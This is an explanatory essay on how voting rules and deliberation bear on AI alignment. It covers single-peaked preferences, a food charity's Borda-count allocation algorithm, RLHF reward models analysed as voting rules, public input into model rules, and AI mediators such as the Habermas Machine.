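Voting works much better when people's rankings are "single-peaked", meaning that the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Ava and Ben's boilers P, Q and R fit on a line from safest to cheapest. If a housemate who liked Q best also voted, Q would beat both P and R by two votes to one. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the person in the middle always beats every other option in a one-to-one vote, and choosing it gives nobody a reason to lie about their ranking.

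The original rankings in the food example are single-peaked too, with the club in the middle. The club would win a series of head-to-head votes even if the staff falsely ranked it last, because the other groups have 54 of the 100 votes.

Discussion might bring people's rankings closer to this shape, even if they still disagree about which option to choose. For example, they could come to see a choice about electricity as a trade-off between cost and pollution, with coal at one end, wind at the other and gas in between.

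List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using data from nine Deliberative Polls, where a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. The polls covered 13 issues, including energy in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and measured the share of participants whose rankings it fitted.

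Across the 13 issues, this share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. On the seven issues that had received the least public attention, it rose by 14 points from an average of 49%. On the three most prominent issues, it started at 75% and barely changed. The share rose more among people who knew a lot about the issue by the end (15 points) than among those who knew less (5 points). But agreement on the best option fell slightly on average and rose on only four issues.

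This supports discussing an unfamiliar issue before voting on it. It is weaker evidence that learning caused the change, since people who knew more at the end may have differed in other ways. In one poll, however, half the participants discussed a local airport first and the other half discussed sharing tax revenue first. Comparing the halves suggested that most of the change came from the discussions rather than from anything people had read or heard beforehand.

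The food charity's stakeholders had little group discussion. They built their models in individual sessions, and only five attended a one-hour workshop, which was mainly about how to combine the models. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues suggest that more polarised groups might need an open discussion as well as a vote.

### How the algorithm would have shared out the food

The researchers tested the finished system on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018. They compared its top choices with the dispatchers' actual decisions and with random choices.

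| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the less-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Inequality (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas and still shortened the typical journey. Evenness alone is easy to achieve, since choosing recipients at random brought the Gini index down to 32. Helping poorer areas without adding distance is more impressive. But these results came from a simulation in which every recipient accepted the food if it was open and handled that type. In practice, a dispatcher might have to try several recipients before one accepted.

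The test also can't show that voting caused the improvement. Every group's average model put distance among its top three factors and favoured recipients in greater need, so one sensible person's model might have done about as well. The researchers didn't compare the vote with a single model or with equal votes for everyone.

### What participants thought was fair

All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer to them. One said it should be "the most fair that you could get". The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but they learned from the models that some volunteers gave a recipient's needs as much weight as travel time. Staff members also found that they disagreed among themselves about how much poverty should count.

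One volunteer cared most about poverty, income and access to fresh food, and saw that the staff gave these much less weight. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it, but learning the staff's priorities made her trust the charity less.

The praise for the Borda count is weaker evidence. Three participants couldn't think of an alternative, and one said he was "okay with it" for that reason. A donor thought the algorithm was fair partly because he had got to know and trust the researchers, which wouldn't reassure somebody who joined the charity later. The participants were also volunteers willing to give up several hours, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food had no vote. The researchers say these clients know little about how food reaches a pantry, and that the charity had no contact details for them. The researchers relied on staff at recipient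 organisations to represent the clients' interests.

The system also recommended compromises more often than groups' favourites. Its top twelve recipients often didn't include any group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those first choices too.

### What the charity uses now

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues planned to deploy the system next, but there is little sign that the voting was ever used. Procaccia's 2026 lecture still presents only the test on past donations. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes a later tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which 412 Food Rescue's dispatchers do use. It grew out of work with Min Kyung Lee, who also worked on WeBuildAI. For each donation, the tool removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, moving up those that are nearby or haven't received a donation for a while. The description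 doesn't mention votes or models of stakeholders.

The staff had given the most weight to distance and time since the last donation. The tool leaves out local food insecurity, one of the needs that the unhappy volunteer wanted to put first. Food Rescue Hero says the figures aren't available everywhere it operates, and that it would like to add them. Still, the stakeholders were supposed to decide by vote whether food insecurity should count, and it was left out for lack of data instead.

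The tool may well have helped. Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that the number of donations to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest has doubled since the tool launched. But she gives no comparison group, and some of those sites would probably have received more anyway after an unusually quiet period.

### Earlier and later voting systems

WeBuildAI adapted a method that some of the same researchers had devised for driverless cars. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They learned a model of each voter and used the models to predict how the public would vote on a new dilemma. They described the resulting decisions as "credible" and meant them for use when all other options have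 failed.

Critics have pointed out, for example in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), that a credible decision isn't necessarily an ethical one. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), one of the website's creators had said it was meant only to describe people's preferences, yet he and two colleagues helped write the proposal to automate decisions with the data. The food charity's stakeholders were in a better position because they knew what their models were for, could correct them, and would have to live with the results.

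In 2018 Rachel Freedman and colleagues gave public opinion a smaller role in kidney exchange, where patients whose donors are incompatible with them swap donors. They asked members of the public which of two patients should receive a kidney, given details such as age and drinking habits. Their program used the answers only to choose between plans that would provide the same number of transplants, so disagreement about who deserved priority could not reduce the number of patients treated.

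More recent designs also give participants a say over the voting rule. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way to divide a budget among local projects. Citizens meet, discuss, and set some of the rule's parameters before they vote. The rule builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together. This lets a minority get some of the projects it wants, whereas a group with 11% of the votes in a Borda count might never see its favourite win. Each participant also gets a receipt showing how their share was spent.

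*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests applying WeBuildAI's method to AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute. Each model would rank the options, and a Borda count would combine the rankings. This is only a suggestion, since the researchers built and ran their test systems themselves. Developers already combine many people's judgements when they train language models, though they usually don't call it a vote.

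## Training a language model on the judgements of people who disagree

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a model that continues text into a useful assistant. Raters, usually paid, see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which can score any answer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its original behaviour.

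The reward model usually relies on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If $r(x)$ is the score of answer *x*, the probability that a rater prefers *x* to *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either one. If one answer leads by one point, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing it. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the raters' choices.

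The formula gives each answer a single score for all raters, so it treats disagreement between them as random error. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that this has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. But when raters hold different values, there is no shared score to estimate, and fitting a single score amounts to combining their preferences.

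### Three opinions of a poem

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem, and raters compare three answers: frank criticism (A), gentle criticism (B) and pure praise (C). Sixty percent of the raters care most about honesty and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% dislike harshness more than flattery and rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
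|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins an average of 1.2 of its two comparisons, B wins 1.4 and C wins 0.4. The best-fitting scores put B 0.3 points above A and about 1.5 above C. The reward model therefore predicts that most raters will prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A.

No set of scores can match all three percentages, but the best fit matches each answer's total wins, which are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. This happens with any set of answers, because if an answer's predicted wins fell short of its actual wins, raising its score would improve the fit. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the scores rank the answers by their average wins, as a Borda count would.

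Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematical identity to a 1929 paper on tournament results. The link to the Borda count is exact only if developers have plenty of comparisons and the reward model can give every answer any score. But the link means that standard training applies a voting rule even when the designers intend to remain neutral, as An and Du (2026) put it in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

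Small engineering decisions can change the rule. Many developers first replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice, to remove noise. A then wins both of its comparisons, B wins one and C none, so A gets the highest score.

Adding near-copies of an answer can also change which answer wins. Suppose the sample included three rewordings of A, and raters chose at random between versions of it. Each version would win an average of 2.7 of its five comparisons, and B would win 2.6. This matters because language models often produce the same answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives an answer less weight when the sample contains many similar ones, though somebody still has to decide what counts as similar.

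The last stage of training can make a model almost always give an answer that had only a narrow lead. In theory, this stage multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{k\,r(x)}$, where *k* measures how strongly the training favours answers with a higher $r(x)$, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model originally gave the three answers equally often, it will give B 51% of the time when *k* is 1, and more than 95% of the time when *k* is 10.

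### Which answer should have won?

40% of the raters rank A last, and none rank B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that broadly acceptable answers like B score higher under the Borda count than answers that divide people. Critics of the rule object that it favours bland options over distinctive ones.

A's supporters can object that most raters prefer it to either alternative. B wins only because the list includes C, which every rater thinks is worse than B. Without C, A would win 60% to 40%. The same objection applied to the food charity's Borda count.

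The rankings can't show whether A or B is better overall, because they don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose each rater's satisfaction runs from 0 for their last choice to 1 for their first. A then has an average of 0.6. If A's supporters would get a satisfaction of *b* from B, then B's average is 0.4 + 0.6*b*, which is higher than A's whenever *b* is more than a third. For the poem this seems likely, since gentle criticism still tells the writer most of what is wrong. But suppose the user asks about a changing mole, and the answers are to see a doctor this week, to wait a few months, or not to worry. The middle answer may be worth very little to people who want a warning. Raters could give the same rankings in both cases, and the reward model would then give the mole answers the same scores as the poem answers.

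Comparisons also don't record which answers people would accept. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the question of what combined ratings measure when several answers to a prompt are acceptable. If everyone who prefers answer A would also be content with answer B, then B is acceptable to everyone, but the data show only a 60–40 split.

### Ignoring a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) judges reward learning by two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality, which is Arrow's condition, requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, it gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all the pairs form one ranking, the scores give the same ranking. The scores in the poem example break the second condition, because the majority's ranking is A, B, C and the scores give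 B, A, C.

The poem satisfies the first condition, because everyone prefers B to C and B scores higher. But a real reward model can't store a separate score for every possible answer, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest version, a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that the standard training method, and a broad family of similar ones, can break both conditions. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the proof but say it can be corrected.)

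Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen even with one rater. In a concrete version of their example, the features are detail and warmth, and the rater cares ten times as much about warmth. The first answer is her favourite because it is far more detailed than the other two. She prefers the third to the second because it is very slightly warmer, though less detailed. If the overall size of the weights is limited, the best fit to her choices puts almost all the weight on detail, which separates the first answer clearly from the others. The reward model then ranks the second answer above the third, although she prefers the third. When several raters disagree, this can happen without an explicit limit, because large differences in score fit badly with the choices of raters who preferred the other answer.

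Hundreds of raters rarely all agree, so Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned about training that relies on a few written principles, which they treat as voters. An answer could then score higher than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic. They show that more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width, aren't guaranteed to fix the problem. For weighted sums, they restore Pareto optimality by assuming an idealised set of comparisons, spread evenly over every direction in which answers can differ, but majority consistency can still fail.

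These proofs use specially built examples, but violations also occur in real data. Nasipuri and colleagues designed a method that penalises violations directly. On one dataset of human preferences, it produced 16% fewer of them than standard training.

Ge and colleagues propose a replacement rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the answers that can go there without breaking a unanimous preference or requiring a ranking that no weighted sum could produce, and it chooses the one with the most head-to-head victories. For the poem it would put A first if a weighted sum can produce the majority's ranking. But the rule assumes that a weighted sum can also describe each rater's preferences, and it doesn't fit easily into the way developers now train reward models.

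### How far average satisfaction can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much satisfaction users could lose because developers see only comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average the method achieves. With a distortion of 2, users could end up with half the average satisfaction they might have had.

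The results depend on β, which measures how reliably raters choose the answer they like more. When β is 5, a rater whose satisfaction would be 1 with one answer and 0 with the other chooses the first 99% of the time. If the difference is only 0.6, the rater still chooses the preferred answer 95% of the time. Strong and moderate preferences therefore lead to nearly the same choices, which makes some loss unavoidable. The table gives approximate bounds for large β.

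| Method | Language model free to change | Language model kept close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between β and a multiple of β² | Grows exponentially with β, or has no limit |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per rater | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

Even the best possible method has a distortion of about 2.5 when β is 5. In the right-hand column, the way developers choose pairs for comparison determines whether RLHF's distortion has a limit. All these figures are worst cases, so they don't show how much satisfaction a typical system loses.

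Nash learning, the method with the best guarantee, doesn't use scores. It trains the language model so that people would prefer its answers to those of any rival model in at least half of comparisons. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model gives each of the three answers some of the time. For the poem it always gives A, which beats both alternatives. Despite the guarantee, A may still be the wrong choice there, since B would satisfy people far more if A's supporters liked B almost as much as A.

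It may be easier to ask raters for a little more information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one is enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that developers already know each person's preferences and examines how to combine them. One of its methods maximises average satisfaction while limiting the harm to any person or group. That limit could rule out frank criticism if the criticism upset 40% of people badly enough. The paper also considers letting one randomly chosen person's preferences decide, which gives nobody a reason to lie about their own. It shows that a single model can give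 each person the same satisfaction, on average, as this lottery would.

### More than one answer

Ava and Ben could buy only one boiler, but a language model can be frank with one user and gentle with another. Some researchers therefore train several reward models, often one for each group of raters with similar preferences. Halpern and some of his co-authors have also developed a method that skips the grouping and looks for a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's. Two reward models, weighted 60% and 40%, would be enough for the poem.

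Developers who collect judgements from people who disagree have to decide how to use those judgements. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims. A model could present the range of reasonable views, adopt whichever perspective the user asks for, or give each answer as often as people in the population would. According to the paper, developers must also say whose preferences define success, because a model can match the overall distribution of answers while misrepresenting particular groups.

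Other researchers borrow the idea of proportional representation from elections, where a party with a fifth of the votes might expect a fifth of the seats. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) examines how a few rankings could represent many people proportionally. Its general results are negative, but it shows that one kind of proportionality is guaranteed when preferences are single-peaked. The poem example meets this condition, because the answers run from frank through gentle to flattering. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies proportional representation when the model answers, rather than during training.

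Proportionality makes sense for opinions and tone, but it is a poor way to decide what a model should refuse. If a tenth of raters see nothing wrong with explaining how to make a bomb, that is no reason to explain it to one user in ten. Giving users the answers they want can also confirm what they already believe, so some researchers want limits on personalisation.

### Asking the public for rules

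A developer can ask people what rules a model should follow instead of asking them to rate thousands of answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already devised Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers using a written list of principles and developers train on its comparisons. In 2023, for Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked members of the public to suggest the principles. Participants submitted statements on an online platform, Polis, and voted on each other's. The process favoured statements that differing groups of participants supported over those with the most votes overall.

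Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, who designed a rival method, complain in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) that the resulting principles are often vague, such as that the AI should be fun or that it should always do the right thing. People can agree on these as easily as legislators agreed on "feasible". Some of the more definite principles could also conflict. For example, under one the AI should correct historical injustices, and under another it should stay unbiased and give only proven facts. As with the Belmont Report, people had agreed on a list of principles but not on which comes first.

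OpenAI started from its existing Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

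The 80% is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doing the ranking had learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training.

Researchers and language models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants never saw the final proposals. They had also judged each answer on its own, without weighing one principle against another. A participant might favour allowing erotica, for example, without having thought about how to protect children.

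OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes public feedback as one of several sources of changes to the rules. Anyone at the company can propose an amendment, and staff from several departments approve the final text, so the public has only an advisory role.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues object to combining values by voting or averaging. They argue that people often seem to disagree only because they are thinking of different situations, and that averaging leaves out what people learn as their values mature. They propose instead a moral graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one value to another means that people consider the second wiser in a particular situation.

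They tested the idea on 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. The imagined users were a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then interviewed the participants about how a chatbot should respond. If someone offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had focused on. It summarised the answers on a card, which the participant could edit. The cards describe how people interpret their values as well as the values themselves, so two people who both say "honesty" can get different cards if one looks for precise wording and the other for the courage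 to speak openly.

Next, participants read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users work out their own view than to hand them a list of viewpoints.

The researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the wisest value for each situation. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that many other arrows point to. The method resembles asking people to recommend the wisest person they know, then asking that person the same question. "Informed autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion mentioned most often, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

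The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. After seeing where their own value was in the graph, 89% of participants called its position fair. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants.

These are impressive results for such divisive subjects, but the method removes some of the disagreement by not counting "pro-life" as a value. People could therefore agree on how a chatbot should talk to the girl without agreeing about abortion. That is still practical agreement of a kind, because the chatbot only has to talk to her. A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a convincing story might sway people. A majority vote also decides every arrow, so the graph doesn't avoid aggregation. The researchers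 suggest separate models or an ordinary vote for disputes that are really about power, where one side must lose.

They had not yet trained a model on the graph when they published the paper, so nobody knew whether users would like the result. They were working on a larger graph and a model to go with it.

### Whether the raters have agreed to anything

In ordinary RLHF, nobody agrees to B. The raters never meet, hear each other's reasons or find out which answer won. They are typically a small group of contractors who follow instructions from an even smaller group of employees. Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic washing", where developers add a range of perspectives without addressing the hard questions about democracy and collective choice. Abramowitz and Mattei point out in *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) that people care about how a decision is made as well as its outcome. A rater who would accept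 B from a fair vote, but not as a company's decision, can't express that by ranking answers.

Defenders of aggregation reply that developers can't avoid it, because a model that gives one default answer to people who disagree resolves their disagreement in some way. Halpern and colleagues argue that describing the method as a voting rule lets people see it, criticise it and compare it with other rules. Raters can also judge more cases than an assembly could ever discuss.

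This is a good reason to choose the rule carefully, but it doesn't show that anyone accepts the result. The food charity's stakeholders came closer to agreement, because they knew that their models would vote and had a say in how many votes each group got. A developer could explain the rule to raters beforehand, show them the outcome and ask whether they accept it. OpenAI could have asked this about its proposals. Klingefjord and colleagues asked it only about a value's place in a diagram.

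Unlike people who lose a vote, users of a language model can often override an outcome they dislike. OpenAI's Model Spec lets them change defaults such as tone, so someone who wants frank criticism of a poem can ask for it. Consent therefore matters most for the rules that users can't change. OpenAI says the more authority a rule has, the less likely the company is to change it in response to public input.

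## An AI mediator that drafts statements for divided groups

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground on political questions. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe developing and testing it with 5,734 people in the UK. Unlike the raters in RLHF, people who use the machine see the winning statement and can say what is wrong with it.

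The system works like a mediator who goes back and forth between people in separate rooms. The participants know that an algorithm writes the statements, and they never talk to one another. A group of about five spends 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
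3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from these predictions. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 to produce several statements.
4. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's winner.
5. Each person privately criticises the winner.
6. The system writes revised statements using the opinions, the criticisms and the first winner. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the best revision.

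The second model is a reward model, trained with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use in RLHF. But it reads one person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts, so it doesn't have to give each draft a single score for everybody. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues recall that when researchers removed parts of the system, the simulated vote based on these predictions proved to contribute the most to winning people's endorsement. They also worry that the model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, and so miscount their votes.

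### Counting the predicted votes

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which starts by comparing every pair of statements. If one statement beats each of the others, it wins. Otherwise the method compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its weakest victory.

Suppose nine people rank three statements. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them C, A, B; and two rank them B, C, A.

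| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A or B | A wins 7–2 |
| B or C | B wins 6–3 |
| C or A | C wins 5–4 |

Each statement loses to one of the others. C beats A directly with 5 votes. But A beats B with 7 votes and B beats C with 6, so the chain from A to C through B has a strength of 6. That is stronger than C's direct victory, so A ranks above C. A's direct victory over B has 7 votes, and the only chain from B to A, through C, has a strength of 5, so A also ranks above B and wins.

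Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which very similar statements can't split the vote. A language model that drafts 16 statements from the same five opinions is likely to produce near-copies, which can change the result, as they did with the poem.

The Schulze method can choose the majority's favourite over a compromise, though. For the poem, it would choose frank criticism, which the majority ranked first, over gentle criticism, which nobody ranked last. In a group split three to two, a statement that pleases three people can beat one that all five would accept. If the other two people's views are to be considered fairly, that has to happen during the drafting and the round of criticism.

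An earlier version of the system combined predicted scores instead of rankings. Its designers tried several formulas for doing this, and choosing among them is much like choosing *p* in the Dutch energy study. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that combining scores may reward exaggeration. They acknowledge that people who use the newer version repeatedly may also learn to manipulate it by misstating their opinions.

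### How the statements did

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

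The machine's advantage over the amateurs was modest, and neither side's statements went through a round of criticism. A further 155 people who had not taken part judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The paper's summary also lists perceived fairness among the advantages, but these judges saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

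In three main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the statement revised after the round of criticism to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked whatever came last, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the criticisms. People ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

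The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of people on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20. The average rose by about eight points, roughly as much as if one person had switched to the larger side in one of every five groups. In the first experiment, the share of groups in complete agreement rose from 23% to 39%.

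The majority grew more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority. Still, minority opinions appear to have influenced the statements at least in proportion to the minority's size. The researchers estimated each side's influence on the wording with a model that turns text into numbers. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average and had 29% of the influence on the first statement, which rose to 36% after the criticisms. The estimate is rough because the position detected in a person's text only partly matches the position that person reports.

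### Which opinions moved

For a more realistic test, the researchers held an online citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, which organises such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and economic status. All the groups discussed the same nine issues over three weekly sessions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the issues.

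| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for prisons and asylum. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but this could have been due to chance. Views on the retirement age and the value of the internet showed no clear shift.

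Tessler and colleagues tested whether people had changed their minds because they read others' opinions rather than the machine's text. They had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without any group statement. Agreement in these groups did not change.

So reading a set of opinions is not enough. But these people also skipped the round of criticism, and writing a criticism may itself make people reconsider. In the comparison with human mediators, views converged to a similar degree when the human's statement won, so the researchers suggested that the mediation matters more than whether an AI does it. They also found that people who endorsed the final statement more strongly had moved closer to their group. They think a good statement allowed people to shift, though people who had already shifted would also be more likely to endorse it.

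Other people's views may influence participants more when participants can reply to them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), researchers measured the gap between the two most extreme opinions in each group, on a seven-point scale, before and after a discussion. The gap shrank by 0.37 points in the control groups and by 0.56 in groups whose members had first reflected on the issue with guidance from an AI. So a group can converge without anyone drafting a statement for it.

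### Endorsing a statement and acting on it

Participants in the UK experiments did not have to act on the voting age or prisons. Black and Atkinson's agents end by agreeing on a named action, but a person can endorse a group statement and still vote against the policy it describes. Tessler and colleagues accept this, saying that people may endorse a statement because it came from a fair process, even if they don't fully share its view. In 2026 they added that the statements are proposals, which participants can still reject.

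Critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never said deliberation should aim for consensus. The designers answer that a statement can record a disagreement, for example that the group agrees on one point but not on another. Such a statement would help the group set the agenda for its next meeting, but the group would still have to decide what to do.

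Later researchers have mostly built new mediators instead of repeating the original experiment, and some have used them in settings closer to real decisions. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process used with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate online dialogues, then a joint one. They wrote short statements and voted on each other's. The organisers chose those with support on every side, and GPT-4 combined them into clearer ones. Native speakers checked the wording, and everyone voted on the resulting statements.

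Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90% support in all three groups. The top priority was an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. The organisers put the demands into a joint letter for the Alliance for Middle East Peace, the network they were working with, to use in its lobbying. This is closer to practical agreement, because the participants approved something an organisation could act on. But the participants had all chosen to work for peace already, and the demands mostly call on other people to act. Konya and colleagues present the project as a case study. It had no comparison group, so we can't tell what the AI contributed.

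In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediators in simulated disputes that ended in a deal or a walkout. The 164 participants played an online seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey, and a language model played the buyer. Each seller divided 100 points among the refund, the two sides' bad reviews and the apologies according to how much each mattered to them, so there was sometimes room for a trade. An AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did, and suggested more trades. There was only marginal evidence that it also led to better deals for the two sides combined. The mediators could see how both sides had assigned their points, but real negotiators might prefer to hide their priorities.

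When people had real money to give away, AI facilitators did not clearly help them agree. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a donation budget between charities, with $7,200 at stake in total. In the larger of their two experiments, each group held one five-minute discussion without a facilitator and two with different AI facilitators. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but most people preferred having one. Agreement had little room to increase, since the median group scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion.

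An agreement may also need trust to last. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the Habermas Machine in the computing magazine CACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never meet cannot build such relationships. But keeping people apart also protects them from pressure to please the others. The researchers say it is still unknown whether a group needs personal trust to carry out what it has agreed.

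### How vague wording wins support

Statements can win support by saying very little. In the UK experiments, outside judges found the machine's statements more informative than the human ones, which is some evidence that they didn't win support this way. But those groups had at most five members. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues warned that larger groups might get "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. This would be easier to check than one enormous summary. But a view held by one person at every table, 100 people in all, could disappear in the first round.

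Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) show in *Agora* how people learn to be vague. Agora is a tool for practising finding consensus. The user writes a policy and revises it to win more support, while a language model predicts how strongly each of 90 Americans would support it, based on interviews they gave earlier. The researchers randomly assigned 44 students to two versions of the tool and offered a $50 bonus for the policies with the most support. In the full version, students could click on any of the 90 people and hear them explain their views in their own voices. In the other version, students saw only how support was distributed.

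Students in both groups reached about 70% to 75% predicted support on average. But those who could hear the explanations wrote statements that acknowledged opposing views more often (0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also felt they understood other people better. Their policies were not clearly more specific or better justified. One student with the basic version described adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself", and one with the full version concluded, "the less you say, it seems better."

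This is a small study of students, and a model predicted the support, so it can't show that the 90 people would accept any of the policies. But it does show that a support score can fail to distinguish a considered compromise from an evasive one. The Habermas Machine also selects drafts by predicted approval, although its users can complain in the next round that a statement is too vague.

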